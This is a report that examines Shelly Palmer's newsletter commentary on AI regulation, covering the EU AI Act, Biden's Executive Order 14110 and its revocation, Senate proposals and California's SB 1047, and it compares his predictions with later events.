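# Shelly Palmer on AI regulation in the United States and the European Union

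## Palmer's case against the EU AI Act and advice to businesses

Shelly Palmer is an American technology consultant and Syracuse University professor who writes a daily newsletter on business and technology. The university's faculty profile, *Shelly Palmer*, also lists a weekly Adweek column, regular commentary on CNN and CNBC, and five books. Since 2023, Palmer has commented in the newsletter on AI rules in the United States and the European Union as lawmakers proposed, passed and, in some cases, abandoned them. Many of the posts are short and mostly relay the news, with a little opinion.

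Palmer also has a business interest in the subject. His consultancy, The Palmer Group, sells Fortune 500 companies advice on AI strategy and governance. A note on his posts describes them as unsponsored opinion written with AI assistance, but some of their readers are potential clients. It is hard to say whether this interest favors strict rules or opposes them, because such rules cost these companies money but also lead them to seek advisers.

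These rules differ considerably in legal force. Once an EU regulation applies, it is law in all 27 member states without national parliaments passing their own versions, although national authorities do much of the enforcement. A US executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It affects private firms only through powers those agencies have under existing statutes, and a later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. A state bill has no force until a legislature passes it and a governor signs it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Even a signed state law can be challenged in court. In April 2026, the US Justice Department joined a challenge to Colorado's AI law by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Wharton's *EU AI Act Update*, the case is shaping up as an early test of the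 states' authority over advanced AI.

### The three posts

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Palmer's first post on it, "We Need These and I Hate Them!", apparently dates from mid-May 2023, when committees of the European Parliament had just voted to add duties for the large models behind chatbots. Palmer accepted that AI needs rules but complained that this draft went too far. In Palmer's view, it would limit productivity in the EU and could spread around the world as the GDPR, the EU's 2018 privacy law, had done. Other governments wrote laws similar to the GDPR, and many multinationals found it simpler to apply one standard everywhere than to treat Europeans separately. People who study EU law call this spread the Brussels effect.

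Negotiations over the draft continued for months. The Parliament's version, for instance, set a top fine of €40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the final law lowered the fixed amount to €35 million but kept the 7%. Negotiators settled the main points in December 2023, and Palmer wrote about the Act again that month. That post seems more a report of the deal than a new argument.

Palmer published the third post in August 2024, the month the Act entered into force. He called the fines "crazy high", expected some AI models to disappear from the EU market, and told businesses to call their "AI compute reps", presumably the account managers at the companies selling them computing power and access to models.

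### What the Act requires

American readers may find the EU AI Act's design unfamiliar. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst (2026) trace it to European product-safety law, which covers products such as toys and lifts. Manufacturers must show that a product is safe for its intended purpose before selling it. The Act applies this idea to software, and the burden depends on what the software is for.

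The EU AI Act bans a few uses outright, including social scoring, some kinds of predictive policing, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are used in a listed sensitive area such as hiring, education or credit scoring, or as a safety part of a regulated product. These requirements cover risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. Transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots have had to tell users that they are not human, and deepfakes have had to carry labels. Most other software, such as spam filters, has no specific duties under the Act.

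General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT have separate rules on transparency and copyright. Extra safety and security duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* explains as those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Nearly all of these obligations fall on developers. They must "mitigate" systemic risks, and providers of high-risk systems must address risks only as far as they reasonably can, which is looser than the word "regulation" suggests. Defenders cite this flexibility because it makes the duties easier to meet, while critics object that it makes it harder for companies to be sure they have complied.

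For Palmer's mostly American readers, the reach of the law matters as much as its content. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the law covers any firm, with or without an office in Europe, that places an AI system on the EU market or whose AI output people use in the EU.

The top fine of 7% is higher than the GDPR's 4% but lower than the 10% maximum under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. It applies only to the banned practices. Breaches of most other duties, including the transparency rules, carry a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and that percentage is below the GDPR's. For small firms, PwC's *The EU AI Act Explained* notes, the cap is the lower of the two figures. "Crazy high" is therefore a fair reaction to the 7% rate, but it somewhat exaggerates what an ordinary business user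 faces.

### A worked example: screening job applicants

A US company with €2 billion in worldwide turnover might buy a vendor's software to rank job applications and use the rankings to fill posts in the EU.

The Act applies because the company uses the output in the EU. The vendor is the provider because it developed the system and put it on the market, and the company is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. Recruitment is on the high-risk list. The exception for tools that do only a narrow or preparatory task does not cover systems that profile people, and ranking applicants usually involves profiling.

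Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, though Proskauer's *EU's AI Act* warns that "mere users can also have meaningful obligations", above all with high-risk systems. In this case the company would have to:

- use the software according to the vendor's instructions;
- give the job of overseeing it to people with the competence and authority to overrule it;
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative, so far as it controls them;
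- watch for problems, report serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

If it used the same software to rate existing staff, it would also have to inform them and their representatives beforehand. In many cases, a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

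If the company puts its own name on the tool or modifies it substantially, it becomes the provider and takes on the longer list of obligations. The same can happen if it turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants. Using a chatbot to screen CVs could therefore create more legal work for the company than buying expensive HR software.

The maximum fines follow from the turnover. Since 3% of €2 billion is more than €15 million, the percentage governs.

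| Breach | Maximum under the Act | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice, such as reading applicants' emotions from video where the workplace ban applies | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €140 million |
| Deployer, provider or transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| Misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |

These are maximums, and authorities have to weigh how serious the breach was, whether it was negligent or deliberate, and what the firm did to limit the harm.

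The dates have changed since Palmer's post. In August 2024, the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week before that date and postponed them. Forkast gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In December 2026, the company therefore has about a year before its duties as a deployer of a high-risk system begin. It may have longer, because the 2024 text exempts systems already on the market at the starting date until their design changes significantly. However, the ban on reading emotions has applied since February 2025, and the chatbot rule already applies if applicants talk to a chatbot. The GDPR, which limits decisions made solely by machine, has applied throughout.

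If the company follows Palmer's advice and calls its compute rep, it can learn about the AI model it uses. Pillsbury, another law firm, distinguishes an AI model, such as GPT-4o, from an AI system, such as the ChatGPT website, which wraps the model in an interface. A cloud or model supplier knows about the model, so its rep can say whether the model will stay available in European data centres, where the supplier stores data and for how long, and whether the developer has published the documents that the Act requires for general-purpose models. The call is quite sensible for a business that fears losing a model it depends on, which was the fear in Palmer's post.

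The rep cannot settle much else. The rep cannot tell the company whether it is a provider or a deployer, or whether its use is high-risk, because both depend on what the company does with the software. Morgan Lewis (2026), in its advice on the transparency rules, recommends that businesses start with these questions. The rep also cannot know whether the recruiters understand the rankings well enough to overrule them. The company would do better to call the HR vendor first, because the vendor, as provider, must supply instructions for use. Its next call should be to a lawyer. In August 2024, the first rules due to take effect were the bans, which were six months away. To check its AI uses against them, a company needed a list of those uses, which no supplier could have drawn up.

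### Did AI products leave the EU?

Companies were already withholding AI products from the EU when Palmer predicted such withdrawals, but because of laws other than the AI Act. In June 2024 Apple said that it would not offer EU users Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, or two other functions that year. In a statement reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024), it blamed "regulatory uncertainties brought about by the Digital Markets Act". Apple objected to that law's requirement that its products work with those of rivals. By 7 August the company had decided to offer the features to a small part of its EU user base (Meyer, 2024, *Some European users will get access to Apple Intelligence after all*), and they reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also kept a model that handles images as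 well as text out of the EU in the summer of 2024, because of a dispute under the GDPR over training on Europeans' data.

Palmer's predictions came closest to coming true in April 2025, when Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the multimodal versions. Meta gave no reason in the licence, so the AI Act may or may not have played a part. Three months later, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." The refusal was a protest and did not take Meta's products off the market.

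By contrast, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began watermarking its text in August 2026 by adjusting the model's choice of words so that software can detect the pattern. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who dislikes the Act, thought that the company had complied "in a manner that looks broader than what the law requires". The Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way but gives them some choice in how they do it. A voluntary code that the Commission published in June 2026 can help signatories demonstrate compliance, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), but it does not give them immunity. whyaiman's *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations Now In Force* corrects the common misreading that every AI-written paragraph needs a visible label as well as the hidden mark.

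### Did the Act spread?

The same question applies to the watermark. If a company changes its product more widely than EU law requires, people outside the EU may live with an EU rule their own legislators never passed. This is the corporate side of the Brussels effect, and Palmer was right to expect some of it.

Governments have copied the EU Act less consistently. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk list, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024. In the United States, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that the states were on the way to "imposing a version of EU AI policy" through bills against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's law is the best-known example. The federal government has since turned against such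 laws, as the Justice Department's move in Colorado shows.

The FII Institute (2026) offers one explanation for the slower spread. The GDPR dealt with a single kind of risk, privacy, while an AI law has to address safety, accuracy, fairness and other concerns, which can conflict with each other. This makes an AI law harder to transfer from one legal system to another. Palmer's comparison with the GDPR therefore holds better for companies than for governments.

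### Has it cost Europe productivity?

This was the most serious charge in the 2023 post, and it is the hardest to check. The high-risk regime, the part of the Act that critics fear most, has not yet applied to anybody, so its duties cannot have directly caused any current gap between European and American productivity. They may have done so indirectly, if firms put off projects because they expected the cost, but measuring that would require knowing what the same firms would have done without the Act.

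The case that the Act holds Europe back still rests on argument, some of it good. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* makes a strong version of it, arguing that if AI is the biggest technological change since the Industrial Revolution, a law that slows its use in, say, schools will make Europe miss the gains, a loss far larger than the modest cost of compliance. This depends on how much the Act would slow such uses, and the first proper evidence should come when the high-risk duties start. Philip Meissner, a professor of strategic management, is quoted in ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026) as saying that the Act "has not made Europe stronger in AI". His statement counts against the European Commission's claim, on its *AI Act* page, that the law positions Europe to lead globally. It does not show that the Act made Europe weaker,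 which is what Palmer predicted.

Even some critics of the AI Act blame Europe's trouble on other things. Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta, called the law a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT. Yet he attributed Europe's trouble to capital and a fragmented market, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*. A group of Estonians writing in Fortune (2025) described how much harder it is to found a company in some European countries than in others, which repealing the AI Act would not change. Founding one takes ten minutes online in Estonia and costs about €200. In Belgium the notary alone costs over €1,000, and in Greece or Italy the process can take months.

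The best evidence for Palmer's case is that the EU itself postponed the central part of the Act by sixteen months. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 in the name of simplification, and Euronews (2025) reported that it attributed the delay partly to slow implementation by member states. According to Forkast, only nine of the 27 had fully designated the authorities that were to oversee the Act by June 2026. By postponing the rules, the EU conceded something to those who said it had asked too much too soon, though how much is disputed. Cooley notes that the amendment leaves the risk-based structure alone, and a critic of the Act in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) complained that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". Net Influencer (2026) observed that the postponed rules were the ones industry had fought hardest, while the rules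 on chatbots and deepfakes went ahead.

Defenders of the Act make an argument that Palmer's posts do not really answer. High-risk uses are likely to be a small minority of all uses of AI, so the law leaves most of the productivity gains alone. It covers decisions in which the affected person has little power and usually cannot see what went wrong. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, gave Euronews the example of somebody who "could be denied a loan because of a biased AI model" and never know it. The rejected applicant in the worked example is in much the same position, and the employer has little commercial reason to find out whether the ranking was fair. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy calls the hope that deregulation would bring Europe an AI industry "magical thinking". Csernatoni (2025) argues in *The EU's AI Power Play* that Europe needs investment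 and its own digital infrastructure, and that loosening the rules endangers democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting norms.

The weak point in this defence is the Act's loose wording. Its duty to mitigate risks "reasonably" protects job applicants only if somebody competent enforces it, and nobody will be able to enforce it for hiring software before December 2027.

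## Biden's executive order, its rescission and Congress

In May 2023, while the European Parliament was adding rules for chatbots to its draft, the US Senate was still deciding whether it wanted an AI law at all. On 16 May a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose prepared testimony appears in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Altman proposed an agency that would license powerful models and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (quoted in thezvi, *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*). Asked where to set the threshold for licensing, he said that the amount of computing used in training would be the easiest measure, and that a test of a model's capabilities would be more accurate but harder to write.

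The law firm Akin Gump (2023) reported in a memorandum that the witnesses at the hearing favored licensing and transparency requirements. This was truer of Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus than of IBM's Christina Montgomery, who wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Palmer wrote about the hearing in a post, "Mr. Altman Goes to Washington". A MediaVillage article with the same title is by Jeff Minsky and expresses his opinions, not Palmer's.

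The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, took up the licensing idea and published a framework that autumn. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists five pillars in the framework, the first of which was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Congress did not enact the framework, and President Biden acted before Congress did, using powers the White House already had.

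### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It covered eight areas, including safety, privacy, civil rights and the government's use of AI. A president can only ask Congress for legislation, although the trade publication MeriTalk writes that the order "directed Congress" to pass data privacy laws.

The part that mattered most to AI companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company developing a sufficiently powerful model had to tell the Commerce Department its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), and the results of its safety tests, though the order did not require the model to pass them.

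Until the department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the figure in the EU AI Act. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed it could reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, though real training runs are much slower.

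Most of the rest of the order directed federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, had to produce guidance on testing models and managing the risks of generative AI. Companies did not have to follow this guidance. Other agencies had to study AI's effects on jobs, hire specialists, and appoint officials to oversee their own AI systems.

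In a post that October, Palmer called the order "misguided political theater". He argued that the White House could not predict how AI would develop, that small open-source projects might matter as much as the big companies, and that the order would produce little substantive regulation.

### The forecast inside the threshold

A compute threshold is based on the forecast that the dangerous models will be the ones that take the most computing to train. This was a reasonable guess in 2023. It was also practical because a developer knows roughly how much computing a model will use before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

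The guess has turned out to be a poor one. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed on X in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. These models are far more capable than anything on sale when Biden signed the order. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions. A commenter there pointed out that, since McCandlish said only "most", the largest Claude models may have exceeded 10^26.

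The same is true of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that GPT-5 took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Even the companies have misjudged the trend. In early 2025 Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a statement posted by the programmer Willison (2025).

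Palmer was right that the White House could not foresee how AI would develop. The order's drafters seem to have known this, since they told the Commerce Department to keep the threshold up to date. A lower threshold, or a capability test like the one Altman preferred, could have kept companies reporting. Palmer's argument is a strong objection to writing a fixed number into law, but a much weaker one to asking companies for their safety test results.

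### Open-weight models and small projects

The order also addressed open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run or modify. According to the order, publication helps innovation but also lets people remove a model's safeguards. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report. In its July 2024 report, the department advised the government to monitor these models but not restrict them for the time being.

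The reporting duty covered both open and closed models, but in practice the threshold excluded the open ones. A common approximation of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model published that December, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 3% of the threshold.

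Palmer therefore had a point about the order's focus. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, anybody will be able to download a model with a dangerous skill about half a year after that skill first appears in a closed model.

Large companies also release open models, though. GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, a large and well-funded Chinese company, and the Llama models come from one of the richest companies in the world. McCandlish's disclosure does not support the argument about small projects either, because a model can fall well under 10^26 operations and still cost far more than a volunteer group can afford. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to the same statement that Willison posted. Small projects matter mainly because they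 can cheaply modify what large companies publish, and a rule on training compute does little about that.

The order reached smaller developers only in biology. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the order's threshold for biological models.

### How much regulation it produced

Palmer's prediction about private companies was close to correct. The order did not create a license or give any official the power to stop a release. The Commerce Department did use the Defense Production Act to collect information from developers. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports, but it never finished the rule. As AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* explains, a president cannot cancel a formally adopted regulation by executive order alone. The reporting duty lacked this protection because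 the rule was never adopted.

The order did more inside the government. The Biden White House said in October 2024 that agencies had completed every task due in the first year on schedule, more than a hundred of them. This was the administration's own assessment, and many of the tasks were to write a report or set up a committee. But some of the output was useful. NIST published its guidance on generative AI in July 2024, and its new AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. "Theater" is too dismissive a word for this work, although the agreements were voluntary.

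The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, criticized the order from the opposite direction. Its *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) called the order a "top-down, one-size-fits-all measure" that threatened to stifle innovation and invite regulatory capture. This is hard to reconcile with Palmer's complaint, because the duty to report test results applied to a handful of companies at most and could hardly have stifled much by itself. AEI's worry makes more sense as a prediction about what later officials might have built on the order, and Palmer's as a description of the order as it stood.

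### The March 2024 policy

Palmer wrote about the subject again in March 2024, in a post on what he called a new executive order. It was actually a memorandum, M-24-10, from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate. Executive Order 14110 had told that office to write it. The distinction matters because the memorandum bound federal agencies and placed duties on private companies only indirectly, through what agencies would buy from them.

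Each agency had to name a chief AI officer and publish a list of its AI uses. For uses that could affect people's safety or rights, it had to test the system in realistic conditions, monitor its performance, and give affected people some way to reach a human. An agency that could not do this by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it obtained a waiver or an extension. A second memorandum, M-24-18, issued in autumn 2024, dealt with AI purchasing.

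Palmer objected that the guidelines viewed the future "through the lens of the past". The objection has some merit. M-24-10 took its definition of AI from a 2018 defense law, and its list of sensitive uses, such as policing, hiring and government benefits, covered things agencies were already doing with software. But an agency deciding who receives a disability payment can make the same mistake with an old statistical tool or a new AI agent, and the requirement to test the system and let people appeal suits both. The memorandum would have been weakest on uses that nobody had yet thought to list.

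### What the revocation ended

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the move as expected. The law firm King & Spalding identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden orders. The Conference Board, a business research group, attributes the repeal to concerns that Biden's order stifled innovation.

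Three days later, Trump issued a replacement, Executive Order 14179. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or change anything that hindered American dominance in AI. It also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias" (O'Brien and Parvini, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, 2025). The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda, according to Mintz's *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* (2025). Later orders built on this one, including a December 2025 order against state AI laws.

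SHRM, the association of human resources managers, observed that agencies had already carried out much of the order's governance work before it was rescinded, but that developers of advanced models no longer had to share their safety results.

| Part of Biden's policy | After the revocation |
|---|---|
| Developers' reports on training and safety tests | Ended |
| M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | A new memorandum replaced it in April 2025 but kept the chief AI officers, the published lists and extra checks on "high-impact" uses |
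| NIST's guidance on generative AI | Still available, and still voluntary |
| AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |

Two other Biden orders from January 2025 also remained in force after Trump's first week in office. Chuang and Chen, in *Trump 2.0 charts new course for US AI policy*, identify them as 14141, on AI infrastructure, and 14144, on cybersecurity. Barnes & Thornburg's *A Look at U.S. Government's Changed Approach to Artificial Intelligence Development* (2025) highlighted the infrastructure order because it opened federal land to data centers. Trump also revoked the infrastructure order in July 2025, and he amended the cybersecurity order.

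The budget office's new memorandum counts against Palmer's view of the old one. It keeps a good part of the old guidelines, even though the administration wanted to clear away Biden's AI policy.

Palmer's column that week, *OpenAI and Softbank launch $500B AI data centre project*, is about Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of private investment in data centers that Trump announced the day after revoking Executive Order 14110. Palmer called the administration "pro-big tech" and the project a first step in securing the country's economy and its digital security. Neither this column nor *OpenAI Operator, Stargate Project and more*, his digest of the week's AI news, mentions the revocation. His enthusiasm for Stargate is an opinion about investment and does not show that he approved of the revocation.

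### Congress after the hearing

Only Congress could have made the order's requirements last longer. In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group, four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a 30-page roadmap, which Palmer covered in a post that month. Its main recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense, according to Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024). It was vaguer about rules, offering "areas of consensus" that deserved consideration and leaving the committees to write bills. The journalist Lazzaro (2024) objected that proposing regulation after a year of supposedly working on it "would hardly feel like rushing".

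By the time Altman testified in the Senate again in May 2025, the discussion had moved from restraining AI to building more of it, and he no longer supported the kind of licensing he had proposed two years before.

By December 2025, CQ-Roll Call (2025) reported, Hawley and Blumenthal were sponsoring a narrower bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". Hawley had also joined a bill to make AI companies liable under product safety law. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, favored a "light-touch" approach. The testing bill would go further than Biden's order, which had companies report on tests they ran themselves, and if enacted, a later president could not repeal it alone.

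## California's AI bills and the question of state rules

States wrote AI laws while Congress held hearings and published roadmaps. California's laws matter most because so many AI developers are based there. Palmer wrote three posts about the state's AI bills in August and September 2024, mainly SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of the most expensive models.

In the August post, Palmer proposed asking what danger an AI law addresses, whom it protects and how the state will enforce it. He then joked that SB 1047's drafters may have watched too much "Black Mirror", the British television series about technology going wrong. The bill's text answers his three questions fairly precisely.

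### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027, a state agency could change the operations threshold, but only the legislature could change the cost threshold.

In 2024 the two tests covered roughly the same models. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which costs about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. If the price fell below about $1.44, a model could meet the computing test but cost too little for the bill to cover it. The bill's dollar threshold would also have risen with inflation.

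A company that adapted someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the extra training and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A business that only used a chatbot had no duties.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, including by well-funded attackers, and be able to shut down training and every copy it controlled. It also had to write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it, put senior staff in charge of the protocol, and publish a version without trade secrets and other sensitive material.

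Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, use it commercially, or use it internally for most purposes other than training and testing.

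Once the model was in use, the developer had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and submit a yearly compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From January 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million. A court could also award damages. Skipping an audit would not normally have led to these fines, though the attorney general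 could have asked a court to order the company to comply.

### Which version Palmer described

The August post matches an earlier draft, in which a new Frontier Model Division would have overseen developers. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), the 3 July version was the latest until 19 August, so Palmer's account was current if he wrote it in the first half of the month. The amendments Wiener announced on 15 August removed the Division and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models above it.

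The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) records that the March draft placed the Division in the Department of Technology. Palmer's post of 18 September still put it there, although the legislature had already dropped it. Readers deciding whether the bill would stifle innovation were therefore considering a regulator that was no longer in the bill.

The amendments also replaced the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in American injury law, as Nathan Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They dropped the threat of perjury charges over false certifications and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and had an interest in presenting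 the bill as moderate, but the final text confirms these points. Some changes made the bill stricter, such as requiring companies to publish their protocols and audit reports, which in the earlier draft would have gone only to the Division.

### Palmer's questions put to the bill

The bill addressed mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. Only the last sounds much like "Black Mirror". The other two involve using a model for things people already try to do. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

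Still, Palmer had some reason for the joke. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opened with an open letter that warned of "human extinction". The analysis described the bill as dealing with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It is fair to ask why a legislature should regulate something that does not exist. The supporters' best answer is that a developer needs security and tests in place before it finishes a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, so a legislature that waits for the first such model will be too late for that one.

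The bill would have protected the public and employees who told the state about dangers, but not job applicants rejected by biased software. Critics worried about start-ups and open-weight models, and the Assembly committee replied that the duties were "not onerous". The bill required no license, exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train, and required a shutdown switch only for copies the developer controlled. The committee added that developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments. If so, compliance would have added little work, and the main benefit would have been that an auditor and the attorney general could check the assessments.

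The open-weight objection is stronger than the committee acknowledged. Developers' tests had to account for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company that has published its model's weights cannot take them back to correct a mistake, as it could if the model were only on its own servers, so it would have needed much more confidence before release. In 2024 even Meta's largest Llama model was well below the computing threshold, so the problem was still in the future.

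Enforcement was the bill's weak point, partly because of the August amendments. The bill was meant to prevent disasters, but the state could fine a developer only after harm had occurred or when it was imminent. Until then, the bill relied on published protocols, audits and court orders. That answers the complaint that officials would punish companies over paperwork, but it also makes it easier for a careless company to ignore the requirements.

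### The rest of the 2024 bills

In his September post, Palmer listed five bills, including SB 1047, and asked whether they protected rights or stifled innovation, but he did not answer the question. Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills that the legislature sent to Governor Gavin Newsom that session, eight of which he had signed by the time the firm wrote.

GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that Newsom signed two bills to protect performers. AB 2602 voids contract terms that let a studio replace a performer's work with a digital copy if the terms lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or union. AB 1836 requires the estate's consent for many uses of a dead performer's digital replica. The laws, which took effect in January 2025, protect people's control over their voices and faces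 while letting studios use the technology with permission.

AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued to block it. Julianne Culey of the Reynolds Center, which trains business journalists, mentions such a law as an example of state action on AI. AB 2013 doesn't restrict what data companies can train on, so any burden on innovation comes from the paperwork and from what competitors or copyright owners might learn from the summary.

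The election bills fared worst. AB 2655 would have made large platforms remove or label deceptive AI content about elections, and AB 2839 restricted people from distributing it. When Newsom signed the deepfake bills, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World asked whether all of them were constitutional. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both laws. The judge ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and that AB 2839 violated free speech. Palmer's choice between rights and innovation does not fit this case well, because the conflict was between voters' interest in honest information and other people's right to speak.

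### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Palmer's post the next day praised the veto as a restraint on "less informed, politically-motivated legislators".

Newsom was kinder to the legislators. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that the state cannot wait for a catastrophe before it acts. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", particularly if Congress does nothing. The charge that the legislators were uninformed is also hard to reconcile with the bill's history, because they revised it repeatedly over several months, partly to meet objections from industry and academics. They may have had political motives, but Newsom may have had them too, since he has to keep technology companies in the state.

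Palmer endorsed the main argument of Newsom's message, that rules should depend on where a system is used rather than its size. Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He added that small, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

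The point about small models has held up well. SB 1047's original threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, going by the training figures from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that 机器之心 reported. The bill also lacked the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order, so it would not have covered the protein model ESM3, whatever its capabilities. Palmer had made a similar complaint about the 2023 order's focus on big companies.

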